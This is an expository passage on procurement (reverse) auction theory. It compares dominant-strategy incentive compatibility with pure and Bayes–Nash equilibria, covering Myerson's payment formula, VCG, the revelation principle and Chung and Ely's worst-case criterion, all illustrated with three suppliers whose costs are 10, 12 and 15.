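# Dominant Strategies and Pure Nash Equilibrium in Procurement Auctions with Private or Commonly Known Costs

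## Procurement auctions and what suppliers know about costs

In a procurement auction, also called a reverse auction, suppliers bid to do a job and the buyer pays. In a familiar example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a government asks firms how much they would charge to pave a road and hires the lowest bidder. Factories also buy parts from competing suppliers, and some blockchain protocols (computer networks with no central operator) buy computing work from whoever offers it. Government purchases of goods and services alone equal about 10 percent of GDP in a typical modern economy, according to *Government procurement and international trade* (McAfee and McMillan, 1989).

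In a procurement auction, the buyer sets the rules and the suppliers choose their bids. A supplier that will be paid its own bid has good reason to bid above its cost, and how far above depends on what it expects its rivals to bid. A buyer who wants to forecast the price or compare sets of rules therefore needs a theory of bidding. When each supplier's cost is private, auction theorists usually look for rules that make truthful bidding a dominant strategy, meaning that a supplier does best by bidding its true cost whatever the others bid. When the suppliers know one another's costs, theorists usually look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a set of bids that no single supplier would gain by changing. The choice between these approaches affects the price the buyer expects to pay, who does the work and which rules the buyer can use.

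### Costs, bids and payments

Suppose n suppliers compete for a job. Supplier i would incur a cost cᵢ if it did the whole job, and it submits a sealed bid bᵢ, the price it asks. The bid need not equal the cost. The buyer then applies a mechanism, which consists of an allocation rule (who does how much of the job) and a payment rule. Write xᵢ for supplier i's share of the work and pᵢ for what the buyer pays it. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, define the supplier's utility as its payment minus its cost:

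uᵢ = pᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

If a supplier's cost for the whole job is 10 and it does the job for 12, its utility is 2. If it does half the job for 7, its utility is again 2, because half the job costs it 5. A supplier with no work and no payment has a utility of zero.

Garimidi and colleagues study work that a buyer can divide among several suppliers. In the simplest auctions, one supplier does everything, so one share equals 1 and the others equal 0. In *Beyond VCG*, Karlin, Kempe and Tamir consider a buyer who must instead hire a team whose combined skills are enough for the task, such as the owners of enough links in a network to connect two points. Immorlica, Karger and colleagues start from the same problem in *First-Price Procurement Auctions*. Karlin and colleagues also state assumptions common to most of this theory: suppliers know the rules, bid to maximise their own profit and do not collude.

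Two payment rules for a single job recur throughout the subject. Under both, the lowest bidder wins. The winner receives its own bid in a first-price (paid-as-bid) auction and the second-lowest bid in a second-price auction.

The social cost is the suppliers' true cost of doing the work, summed over those who do it. If the buyer hires a supplier with a cost of 10 at a price of 12, the social cost is 10 and the remaining 2 is a transfer from the buyer to the supplier. An auction can therefore minimize the social cost and still be expensive for the buyer.

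### Who knows what about costs

A supplier's cost is private if only that supplier knows it. Under complete information, by contrast, all suppliers' costs are common knowledge among the suppliers. The distinction concerns what suppliers know about one another's costs, not what the buyer knows or whether everyone agrees on a probability distribution for the costs they cannot see.

The buyer normally does not know the suppliers' costs in either case. McAfee and McMillan point out that a government which knew the firms' costs would not need a tender, since it could order from the cheapest firm. If the costs were 10, 12 and 15, it could offer a price of 10, or slightly more, and the cheapest firm would accept. "Known costs" in auction theory therefore means costs known among the suppliers. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, makes the general point that whoever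 designs the rules knows less than the participants do as a group, even when the participants know everything relevant about one another. In Serrano's example of a house renovation, the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court cannot verify it. Moore and Repullo (1988) describe a manager who writes an incentive scheme for a team without knowing its working conditions, which all the members know. Similarly, firms in a small industry that hire from the same pool of workers and buy from the same wholesalers might know one another's costs, while the agency that invites their bids knows little about those costs.

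Models with private costs differ in what suppliers know about their rivals' costs. In McAfee and McMillan's model, each firm knows its own cost, while its rivals and the government regard that cost as a random draw from a probability distribution. Domestic and foreign firms draw from different distributions. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Mechanism Design* sets out the usual strong form of this assumption, a common prior, in which the distribution is common knowledge and each supplier derives its beliefs about its rivals from it. In Garimidi and colleagues' model, suppliers with private costs have no prior knowledge of their competitors' costs, so unlike McAfee and McMillan's firms, they have no basis for estimating their chance of winning with a given bid.

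A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is also common knowledge if everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class of students who each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. When one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows. Similarly, if somebody leaks a list of all the costs to each supplier separately, every supplier knows the costs but cannot be sure that its rivals do. The costs become common knowledge if somebody reads the list aloud with every supplier present.

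### What a solution concept is for

The rules of an auction determine how bids translate into work and payments, but not which bids the suppliers will make. A solution concept is a rule for predicting the bids in a given game or, as Serrano treats it, a theory of how the participants behave. Three such concepts matter here. The notation b₋ᵢ stands for the bids of everyone except supplier i.

A bid is a **dominant strategy** if it is a best choice whatever the other suppliers bid. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if bidding one's true cost is always a dominant strategy, meaning that uᵢ(cᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for every alternative bid bᵢ and every set of rival bids b₋ᵢ.

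A **pure-strategy Nash equilibrium** (PNE) is a list of bids, one per supplier, such that no supplier can gain by changing only its own bid. Each bid must be a best reply to the other bids in the list, but it may be a poor reply to different rival bids. The equilibrium is pure because no supplier picks its bid at random. If at least one does, the equilibrium is mixed.

A **Bayes–Nash equilibrium** is a list of bidding plans, one per supplier, that set a bid for every cost the supplier might have. Each supplier's bid is best on average, given the other suppliers' plans and a shared probability distribution over their costs.

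To play a dominant strategy, a supplier needs to know only its own cost and the auction rules. In a pure Nash equilibrium, it must anticipate its rivals' actual bids, and in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, it must know the distribution of their costs and their bidding plans. *Foundations of Mechanism Design* notes that a set of dominant strategies is always a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not consist of dominant strategies. Many games have no dominant strategies.

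### Three suppliers with costs of 10, 12 and 15

Suppose suppliers A, B and C have costs of 10, 12 and 15 for a job that one of them must do in full. The bids and the price depend on the auction and on what the suppliers know.

| Auction | What suppliers know | Solution concept | Bids of A, B and C | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Own cost is enough | Dominant strategies | 10, 12, 15 | 12 |
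| First-price, ties to the cheapest supplier | All costs, as common knowledge | PNE | For example 11, 11, 15 | Any price from 10 to 12 |
| First-price | Own cost; rivals' costs believed independent and uniform on [10, 20] | Bayes–Nash equilibrium | 13.33, 14.67, 16.67 | 13.33 |

In the second-price auction, A wins and receives B's bid of 12. A's bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. A would gain nothing by bidding 11 instead of 10, and would lose its profit of 2 by bidding 13. B could win only by bidding below 10, and would then receive 10 for work that costs it 12.

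In the first-price auction with known costs, A wants to bid as high as it can without losing. ProofWiki's *Definition:Sealed-Bid Auction/First Price* states the exact equilibrium condition for an auction in which bidders buy an item. In procurement, the equivalent condition is that the cheapest supplier bids between its own cost and the second-lowest cost, inclusive, and that the lowest rival bid equals the cheapest supplier's bid. Any price from 10 to 12 meets this condition. Suppose A and B both bid 11. A wins the tie and earns 1. If A bids more, it loses the job to B, and if it bids less, it earns less. B earns nothing, and could win only by bidding below 11, at a loss. B's bid of 11 is odd because B would lose money even if it won at that price, but the definition allows it. The tie rule is also somewhat unrealistic, because a buyer who does not know the costs cannot tell which of the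 tied suppliers is cheapest. Theorists adopt such rules because otherwise A would want to undercut B by the smallest possible amount, and no smallest amount exists.

When the suppliers know only their own costs and the distribution, a supplier with cost c bids

b(c) = c + (20 − c)/3

To see why, suppose A's two rivals follow this formula. A rival then bids above b exactly when its cost is above (3b − 20)/2, which happens with probability 3(20 − b)/20 for any b between 13.33 and 20. A must beat both rivals, so its expected profit from bidding b is (b − 10) × [3(20 − b)/20]². At 13.33, A is certain to win and earns 3.33. At 14 it would earn 4 but win only 81 percent of the time, averaging 3.24, and at 13 it would be certain to win but earn only 3. The same calculation at any other cost gives the general formula. *Foundations of Mechanism Design* derives the two-supplier version with costs uniform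 on [0, 1], where each supplier bids (1 + c)/2, halfway between its own cost and the highest possible cost. With three suppliers, the mark-up is a third of the distance between those two costs instead of half.

These prices do not show which auction is cheaper in general. A bids 13.33 regardless of its rivals' actual costs, while the second-price payment depends on those costs. If B's and C's costs had been 16 and 18, the buyer would have paid 16 in the second-price auction.

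Even when every supplier knows every cost, the outcome can fall outside the complete-information equilibria if the costs are not commonly known. Suppose that in the example the list of costs leaks to each supplier separately before a first-price auction, and that each believes the other two have not seen it and still bid by the formula above. A expects B to bid 14.67, so it bids 14.67 and counts on winning the tie. B expects A to bid 13.33, so it bids just under that. B wins, and the job costs society 12 instead of 10.

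### The usual pairing

According to Garimidi and colleagues, the standard practice is to require a dominant-strategy incentive-compatible (DSIC) mechanism when suppliers know nothing about each other's costs, since they would otherwise lack the information to decide how to bid. When costs are common knowledge, the requirement is relaxed to a pure Nash equilibrium (PNE).

The definitions do not require this pairing. A dominant strategy is best whatever a supplier believes about its rivals, so the concept also applies when costs are commonly known, and Serrano observes that dominance is compatible with both kinds of information. In the second-price auction above, truthful bids produce a price of 12 whether or not A, B and C know each other's costs. Private costs do not by themselves require dominance either. According to the survey *Implementation Theory*, Bayesian Nash equilibrium replaces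 Nash equilibrium when agents are incompletely informed, and Moore and Repullo likewise treat a Bayesian equilibrium as the natural aim where preferences are private, as in auctions. Karlin and colleagues use both dominance and Nash equilibrium with private costs. They require truthful mechanisms but measure overpayment against a benchmark modelled on the Nash equilibria of a first-price auction.

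A paper's assumption about what suppliers know can follow from its choice of auction rules. Two of the three mechanisms in Garimidi and colleagues' paper do not make truthful bidding a dominant strategy, and the paper gives this as its reason for assuming complete information, which lets it analyse their pure Nash equilibria. Pairing private costs with DSIC and known costs with PNE is a convention, and both pairings need to be justified. The first requires a reason for a designer to insist on dominant strategies when Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition, and the second requires an explanation of why suppliers who know each other's costs would also choose bids that are best replies to one another.

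## Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility and the payments it fixes

Written out in payments and costs, the condition for a mechanism to be dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) is that, for every supplier i, every true cost cᵢ, every alternative bid bᵢ and every vector of rival bids b₋ᵢ,

pᵢ(cᵢ, b₋ᵢ) − cᵢxᵢ(cᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) − cᵢxᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ)

A mechanism is not DSIC if a supplier could gain from a false bid against even one set of rival bids, including mistaken or absurd ones. Economists also call DSIC mechanisms truthful or strategy-proof.

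Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires only that bidding one's cost do at least as well as any other bid, so other bids may be dominant strategies too. Suppose a buyer excludes supplier C from an auction but asks for its cost, and uses the answer as a ceiling on what it will pay A or B. C earns nothing whatever it answers, so every answer, true or false, is a dominant strategy. A very low answer would put the ceiling below A's and B's costs and leave the job undone. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) count among the weaknesses of strategy-proof mechanisms that the truth may not be the only dominant strategy and that a different one may lead to the wrong outcome.

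In *Introduction to Mechanism Design* (2007), Nisan shows that DSIC amounts to offering each supplier a price list. Given the rival bids, the list sets a price for each amount of work that does not depend on the supplier's own bid, and the buyer assigns the amount that would be most profitable for the supplier at its reported cost. In a second-price auction with rival bids of 12 and 15, supplier A's list offers 12 for the job and 0 for no work. If A's cost is 10, it wants the job at 12 and gets it by bidding 10. A first-price auction offers no such list, because A would be paid its own bid.

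### How DSIC differs from similar conditions

Ex post incentive compatibility is generally weaker than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. It requires truthful bidding to be a best reply for every possible set of true costs, but only when rivals also bid truthfully. The two conditions are equivalent when costs are private and the buyer accepts only bids that could be true costs. A supplier's profit then depends on its rivals' bids and not on their true costs, and any bids the rivals submit could be the truthful bids of suppliers with other costs. Therefore, if truthful bidding is a best reply whenever rivals are truthful, it is a best reply to any bids they submit.

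The conditions differ when one supplier's cost depends on another's information. Suppose two firms bid to dig a tunnel, and each has tested the rock at one end. The results are 10 for firm 1 and 14 for firm 2. Each firm's cost is its own result plus half of its rival's, so the costs are 17 and 19. The buyer asks for the results, hires the firm that reports the lower number, and pays it one and a half times the other firm's number. If both firms tell the truth, firm 1 receives 21 and earns 4. Telling the truth is a best reply to a truthful rival, because the winner's profit is then its rival's result minus its own, so a firm wants to win exactly when its own result is lower. But firm 2 could report 11 instead of 14 and still lose, with no change in its profit. Firm 1 would then receive 16.50 for work that costs 17, and would have done better to report 12 and lose.

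Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, state that in auctions that sell an object, there is generally no efficient mechanism with dominant strategies when a bidder's value depends on its rivals' information. A generalized second-price auction still makes truthful reporting an ex post equilibrium, but it usually has many other ex post equilibria, most of them inefficient.

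Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that truthful bidding be best on average, given truthful rivals and a shared probability distribution over their costs. With the three suppliers whose costs are independent and uniform on [10, 20], the buyer could ask for their costs, hire the supplier that reports the lowest cost, c, and pay it c + (20 − c)/3, which is what a supplier with cost c would bid in a first-price auction. Truthful reporting is then best on average but not dominant. If A has a cost of 10 and learns that its rivals have reported 12 and 15, it can report just under 12 and receive almost 14.67 instead of 13.33.

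Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposes a condition stronger than DSIC. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a deviation first departs from it, the best possible outcome of the deviation is no better than the worst possible outcome of the strategy. Truthful bidding in a sealed-bid second-price auction does not meet this condition. With a cost of 10, A could earn nothing by bidding 10 and losing, or earn 10 by bidding 13 and winning at a price of 20. To see that 10 is still the better bid, A must compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. The condition is met in a falling-price auction, where the buyer starts high and lowers the price until only one supplier remains. At a price of 14, A earns nothing if it leaves, and cannot do worse than that if it stays and plans to leave at 10. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof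 Mechanisms* (2025) proves that a broad family of ascending auctions, the equivalent format for selling, is obviously strategy-proof.

The dominant bid in a sealed second-price auction may still be fairly easy to find. According to *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), a bidder can find it by comparing only neighbouring bids. In a procurement auction with whole-number bids in which nobody wins a tie, lowering a bid from b to b − 1 matters only if the lowest rival bid is exactly b. The supplier, whose cost is c, then wins the job at a price of b and gains b − c, so lowering the bid helps as long as b is above c. DSIC concerns incentives, which people do not always follow. Saijo and colleagues cite laboratory second-price auctions in which very few subjects revealed their true valuations.

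### Why a higher bid cannot bring more work

In *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, Archer and Tardos show which allocation rules a buyer can use if truthful bidding must be a dominant strategy, and what the buyer must then pay. Theorists often call this result Myerson's lemma, after Roger Myerson's 1981 paper on single-object auctions.

Hold the rivals' bids fixed, and write x(b) and p(b) for one supplier's share of the work and its payment when it bids b. Consider two possible costs, a lower one c and a higher one d. A supplier with cost c must not gain by bidding d, and a supplier with cost d must not gain by bidding c:

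p(c) − c·x(c) ≥ p(d) − c·x(d)

p(d) − d·x(d) ≥ p(c) − d·x(c)

Rearranging the two inequalities gives a lower and an upper limit for the difference between the payments:

c·[x(c) − x(d)] ≤ p(c) − p(d) ≤ d·[x(c) − x(d)]

Since c is less than d, both limits can hold only if x(c) is at least x(d), so the supplier's share cannot rise with its bid. If a higher bid brought more work, the buyer would have to pay at least d per extra unit to satisfy a supplier with cost d, and a supplier with cost c would then pretend to have cost d.

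Some plausible allocation rules break this condition. A buyer who distrusts very low bids might hire the second-lowest bidder, but the lowest bidder could then win by raising its bid, and no payment rule would make truthful bidding dominant. Archer and Tardos give a less obvious example from scheduling. Suppose a buyer has jobs of sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1 to assign to two machines of almost equal speed, whose owners know their true speeds. The buyer assigns the largest job first and gives each job to the machine that would finish it sooner. The faster machine gets the job of size 2 and the slower one gets the other two, which total 2.2, so the faster machine's owner can get more work by understating its speed.

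The condition can also rule out the best allocation. If some jobs matter more than others, a buyer may want to minimize the weighted sum of their completion times. The best schedule sometimes gives the faster machine a small, important job and the slower machine a larger one. A truthful mechanism cannot always choose that schedule, and Archer and Tardos prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a weighted sum below 2/√3 (about 1.15) times the minimum.

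### The payment formula

The same two limits determine the payment. Take the range from the supplier's bid b to some higher bid B and divide it into steps of width h. Between t and t + h, the payment falls by at least t and at most t + h per unit of work lost. Adding up all the steps gives a lower and an upper limit for the total fall, p(b) − p(B), and these limits differ by h·[x(b) − x(B)]. The share never exceeds 1, so the limits are at most h apart. As h shrinks towards zero, only one value is left:

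p(b) − p(B) = b·x(b) − B·x(B) + ∫ x(t) dt, with the integral running from b to B

If a supplier that bids B gets no work and no payment, this becomes

p(b) = b·x(b) + ∫ x(t) dt, with the integral running from b upward

The supplier receives its bid for the work it does, plus the area under the curve of x to the right of its bid.

These payments also suffice to make truthful bidding dominant if x never rises with the bid. A truthful supplier with cost c earns the area under the curve to the right of c. If it bids a higher amount b, it loses the area between c and b and gains only (b − c)·x(b) on the work it still gets. It cannot gain overall, because this rectangle fits under the curve between c and b. If it bids below its cost, it adds the area between b and c but loses (c − b)·x(b), a rectangle that contains the added area.

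Suppose the buyer gives 60 percent of a job to the lowest bidder and 40 percent to the second-lowest, and suppliers A, B and C have costs of 10, 12 and 15 for the whole job. If B and C bid truthfully, A gets a share of 0.6 with any bid below 12, 0.4 with a bid between 12 and 15, and nothing with a bid above 15. If A bids 10, its payment under the formula is 10 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 8.40, for work that costs it 6.

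Paying each winner the next-higher bid per unit of work does not make truthful bidding a dominant strategy. Under this rule, A would receive 7.20 and earn 1.20 by bidding its true cost. If it bid 13 instead, it would get 40 percent of the job at a price of 15 per unit and earn 2. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that Google's early advertising auctions based the price of each position on the next bid down, and that the company incorrectly claimed the format was strategy-proof.

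Archer and Tardos derive the formula with calculus, assuming that x changes smoothly with the bid. When one supplier must do the whole job, x drops from 1 to 0 at a single bid. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, point out that the calculus fails in such cases, since the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. They prove that the conclusion still holds: for any monotone allocation rule, all truthful payment rules differ only by a constant. *Myerson's Payment Characterization* adds that a similar theorem holds under Bayesian incentive compatibility, with the share and the payment averaged over the rivals' possible costs.

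The formula also requires the area under the curve to be finite. Otherwise, according to Archer and Tardos, no truthful payment rule can guarantee that truthful suppliers never make a loss. For example, if a supplier that bids b against a single rival bid of r gets a share of r/(r + b), its share shrinks so slowly as b rises that the area is infinite. The buyer can avoid this by refusing bids above some maximum.

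### Threshold payments and the VCG mechanism

When one supplier must do the whole job, x is 1 up to some bid T and 0 above it. The area under x to the right of a winning bid b is T − b, so the winner receives b + (T − b) = T. This is the threshold payment, the highest bid with which the winner would still have won. With bids of 10, 12 and 15 in a second-price auction, A could have bid up to 12 and still won, so it receives 12.

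Threshold payments work with any allocation rule under which a supplier cannot start winning by raising its bid. Suppose the buyer favours B by subtracting 3 from B's bid before comparing the bids. B wins with a bid of 12, which counts as 9 against A's 10. B would have won with any bid below 13, so the buyer must pay it 13.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to buyers who need a team of suppliers. The buyer hires the feasible set of suppliers with the lowest total bid and pays each winner its threshold payment. Suppose links P and Q together connect two points, and link R connects the same points by itself. P bids 3, Q bids 4 and R bids 10, so the buyer hires P and Q. P could have bid up to 6 and still won, and Q up to 7, so the buyer pays 13 in total, more than R's bid.

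Nisan explains why truthful bidding is dominant in this mechanism. A winner's threshold payment equals the lowest total bid of any feasible set without that winner, minus the bids of the other winners. Its profit is therefore

(lowest total bid without it) − (its true cost + the other winners' bids)

The supplier cannot influence the first term and wants the second to be as small as possible. The buyer minimizes the second term if the supplier reports its true cost. Because truthful payments are unique up to a constant, Nisan also concludes that every truthful mechanism that always hires the cheapest set must use VCG payments.

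### The revelation principle

Instead of asking suppliers for their costs, a buyer could hold several rounds of bidding or ask for some other kind of message. By the revelation principle, these alternatives allow no new outcomes if the buyer requires dominant strategies. If suppliers have dominant strategies in some mechanism, then there is also a mechanism where reporting their true costs is a dominant strategy and they get the same work and payments.

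Suppose the buyer halves every bid before running a second-price auction. A supplier with a cost of 10 then has a dominant strategy of bidding 20. The buyer could get the same result by asking suppliers for their costs and doubling them itself before applying the same rules.

The general proof works the same way. Let sᵢ(cᵢ) be supplier i's dominant strategy when its cost is cᵢ. In the new mechanism, each supplier reports a cost, and the buyer plays that supplier's dominant strategy for the reported cost under the old rules. If supplier i has cost cᵢ but reports d, it gets the result of playing sᵢ(d) in the old mechanism. Because sᵢ(cᵢ) is dominant there, sᵢ(d) does no better, whatever the other suppliers do. Reporting the true cost is therefore a dominant strategy in the new mechanism.

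This is why theorists who require dominant strategies usually study only truthful mechanisms. The argument does not cover the first-price auction, which has no dominant strategies, so a buyer who insists on truthfulness gives up formats like that one. The principle also does not account for how easy a mechanism is to use. Applied to the auction with a falling price, it produces a sealed second-price auction, in which truthful bidding is dominant but no longer obviously dominant. Nisan adds that auctions with several rounds can require much less communication or computation. The principle can also fail for other solution concepts, and Chung and Ely give a counterexample for the repeated elimination of dominated strategies.

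### A Nash equilibrium with the wrong winner

A truthful mechanism can have other equilibria besides the truthful one. In the second-price auction with costs of 10, 12 and 15, suppose C, the most expensive supplier, bids 0 and A and B both bid 20. C wins and receives 20, earning 5. No other bid would earn C more, because A's and B's bids set the price it receives. A or B could win only by bidding 0 or less, and would then receive at most 0 for work that costs A 10 and B 12. The bids are therefore a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (PNE), in which the job costs society 15 instead of 10 and the buyer pays 20 instead of 12. The outcome could be much worse, since even with a cost of 1,000, C would win in equilibrium if it bid 0 and its rivals bid 1,001.

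None of these bids is a dominant strategy. Against C's bid of 0, A does equally well with 20 and with 10. But if the lowest rival bid were 14, A would earn 4 by bidding 10 and nothing by bidding 20, and 20 never does better than 10. Similarly, if the lowest rival bid were 5, C would lose 10 by bidding 0 and nothing by bidding truthfully. Requiring dominant strategies leaves only the truthful bids of 10, 12 and 15. A can bid 20 in a PNE because A loses nothing by doing so when C bids 0. Saijo and colleagues note that many strategy-proof mechanisms have several Nash equilibria, some of which produce the wrong outcome.

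Suppliers who bid independently are not very likely to end up in this equilibrium. If A bid its cost, C would receive 10 for work that costs it 15, and A has no reason to prefer a bid of 20. A cartel might choose this equilibrium, because no member could gain by breaking the agreement alone. The usual assumption that suppliers do not collude therefore matters here.

The equilibrium still exists when costs are private. As long as no cost exceeds 20, C can always bid 0 and A and B can always bid 20, and none of them would gain from another bid, whatever the others' costs. These strategies therefore form an ex post equilibrium. This is consistent with the equivalence between DSIC and ex post incentive compatibility, which concerns only truthful bidding. If the buyer carried out these strategies on the suppliers' behalf, as in the proof of the revelation principle, it would ignore their reports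 and hire C for 20 every time, so they would have no reason to lie.

### How much freedom over payments remains

Suppose a buyer wants to hire the lowest bidder but thinks 12 is too much to pay A. Under DSIC, the buyer can adjust a supplier's payment only by an amount that the supplier receives whether it wins or loses. This amount may depend on rivals' bids but not on the supplier's own bid. A positive amount makes the auction more expensive, while a negative amount acts as an entry fee, so truthful suppliers that lose the auction also lose money. Threshold payments are therefore the lowest the buyer can offer with this allocation rule if truthful suppliers must never make a loss.

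The buyer has slightly more choice over the price if there are gaps between possible costs, as Nisan notes for whole numbers. If costs are in whole dollars and A loses ties, then A should win against a bid of 12 only if its cost is 11 or less, and any price from 11 to 12 would make truthful bidding dominant. Without such gaps, the buyer can pay less only by changing the rule for who gets the job. If it announces that it will refuse all bids above 11, A's threshold falls from 12 to 11 and the buyer saves 1. But if A's cost had been 11.50, nobody would have done the work.

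## Why private costs lead designers to require dominant strategies

Suppose supplier A has a cost of 10 and knows nothing about its rivals' costs. In a first-price auction, A would like to bid just below the lowest rival bid, but it does not know the costs behind that bid, and its rivals are also guessing at A's cost. In a second-price auction, A can bid 10 without considering its rivals, and the buyer can expect a supplier with a cost of 10 to bid 10.

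Garimidi and colleagues rely on this argument in their March 2026 paper when they insist on DSIC for suppliers with private costs. Li and Dworczak (2020), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, give a similar reason for the practical appeal of dominant strategies. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Each supplier knows its own cost but not its rivals' costs.
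2. If a supplier has no dominant strategy, its best bid depends on what its rivals bid.
3. The suppliers have no agreed probability distribution for one another's costs, so they cannot work out a Bayes–Nash equilibrium instead.
4. The buyer should choose rules under which each supplier can tell what to bid and the buyer can tell what to expect.

If all four hold, the buyer should give every supplier a dominant strategy and, by the revelation principle, can do so without loss by using a DSIC mechanism.

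The second premise is true by definition, but the first fails when a supplier is unsure of its own cost, as a builder may be before surveying the site. *Knightian Auctions* studies the sale of a single good to bidders who are similarly unsure of their own values, and proves that no dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee much more social welfare than giving the good to a random bidder. A mechanism can do better if its designer assumes only that bidders avoid dominated strategies. The rest of this section assumes that suppliers know their own costs.

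### Bidding without an agreed distribution

A supplier can have beliefs about its rivals that nobody else shares. Suppose A has a cost of 10 and thinks the lowest rival bid in a first-price auction is equally likely to be anywhere from 12 to 18. Its expected profit from a bid of b in that range is (b − 10)(18 − b)/6, which is highest at 14. If A instead thinks the range is 11 to 13, its best bid is 11.50. A knows what to bid in either case, but the buyer cannot predict the bid because it does not know what A believes.

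A supplier with no beliefs about its rivals can still rule out some bids. In a first-price auction, it never makes a loss if it bids above its cost, a property that Garimidi and colleagues call ex-post safety. It could also choose a specific bid without using probabilities, by minimizing its greatest possible regret, meaning the profit it could miss because it did not know the rival bids. Suppose the buyer refuses bids above 20 and A has a cost of 10. If A bids b and wins, a bid of almost 20 might also have won, so A misses up to 20 − b. If A loses, a bid just under b might have won, so it misses up to b − 10. The larger of these amounts is smallest when b is 15. By the same rule, B and C, with costs of 12 and 15, would bid 16 and 17.50. A would win at 15, compared with a price of 12 in the second-price auction.

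Suppliers can therefore still choose a bid without an agreed distribution. The lack of one is mostly a problem for the buyer, who cannot tell whether a supplier is minimizing regret, relying on a private guess or adding its usual mark-up.

Li and Dworczak argue that even this is not a sufficient reason to use a simple mechanism, because a buyer may do better with rules whose outcome it cannot predict. In one of their examples, a rising-price auction lets bidders jump to a higher price. In the procurement version, the price falls from 20 and any supplier may call out a lower price at any time. If nobody does, B leaves at 12 and A wins at that price. If A calls out 11 while the price is still 18, B and C leave at once and the buyer pays 11. A supplier that reasoned carefully would not do this, so the buyer cannot predict whether A will, but allowing it does not make the buyer worse off.

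In that example, the more complicated rules do at least as well as the simple ones and sometimes better. Li and Dworczak also describe a trading platform where more complicated rules do strictly better however the traders behave, as long as they avoid obviously bad strategies. But they show that in single-item auctions with private values, under standard conditions, no mechanism beats the best dominant-strategy auction in every case. The fourth premise still needs a result showing what the buyer gains or loses by insisting on predictable bids.

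### Wilson's criticism of common knowledge

The usual alternative to dominant strategies assumes that suppliers have a common prior about costs and that this prior is common knowledge among them. The economist Robert Wilson criticized game theorists for relying on assumptions of this kind, and his 1980s survey *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* examines whether familiar trading rules perform well across a wide class of environments. The rules of an auction may well be common knowledge, since the buyer publishes them, but one supplier's estimate of another's cost usually is not.

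Jiangtao Li (2017) points out in *Essays on Mechanism Design* that if costs are independent, the standard model makes each supplier's beliefs about its rivals common knowledge, even though its cost is private. Li finds this peculiar in a field concerned with private information, because people seem to know at least as little about one another's beliefs as about one another's preferences. The model also leaves out errors about beliefs, such as when supplier A bids on the mistaken assumption that supplier B expects A's cost to be high.

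Wilson's criticism is a reason to look for rules that do not depend on such details, but dominant-strategy mechanisms are only one kind. A buyer could instead ask each supplier for its cost, its beliefs about rivals' costs, its beliefs about rivals' beliefs, and so on, and use all the answers. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, observe that researchers responded to Wilson by studying simple mechanisms, but had little theoretical reason to expect that dropping common-knowledge assumptions would lead to simpler rather than more complicated rules.

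If a buyer wants a particular allocation whatever the suppliers believe, the need for dominant strategies follows fairly directly. Suppose the buyer asks only for costs and always wants to hire the cheapest supplier. The mechanism must work even if supplier A is certain that B's and C's costs are 12 and 15. If B and C report truthfully, A must then have no reason to lie against those two reports. The same applies to every other pair of costs that A might be certain of, so truthful reporting must be an ex post equilibrium. With private costs, it is therefore also a dominant strategy.

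*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) studies when this equivalence holds for mechanisms in general, including those in which participants report their beliefs. It holds when the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of preferences. It also holds when participants' utility is linear in money and the designer can set payments freely, but it can fail if payments have to balance.

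According to *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2018), this result generally does not cover a designer who wants to maximize revenue. Similarly, a buyer who wants a low price has no fixed allocation in mind. It would hire different suppliers under different beliefs if that saved money, so it needs to know whether using those beliefs could do so.

### Chung and Ely's worst-case criterion

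Chung and Ely consider an auctioneer who wants to maximize expected revenue. As Yamashita and Zhu describe the problem, the auctioneer has an estimate of the joint distribution of the bidders' values, perhaps from similar past auctions, but no reliable information about what the bidders believe. The bidders may know more than the auctioneer, or they may be wrong.

The seller judges each mechanism by its worst case, the lowest expected revenue over all the beliefs the bidders might have. In symbols, it chooses a mechanism Γ to solve

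max over Γ of [ min over μ of R(Γ, μ) ]

where μ describes the bidders' values and beliefs, and R is the expected revenue. The values must follow the seller's estimate, but the beliefs can be anything. In a dominant-strategy auction, truthful bidding is an equilibrium whatever the bidders believe, so R is the same for every μ. In other auctions, R can vary. Chung and Ely prove that, under a regularity condition, the best dominant-strategy auction solves this problem.

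The regularity condition concerns virtual values, which are bidders' values minus an allowance for the profit that private information lets them keep. In procurement, the equivalent is a virtual cost. If suppliers' costs are independent, with distribution function F and density f, a supplier's virtual cost is

c + F(c)/f(c)

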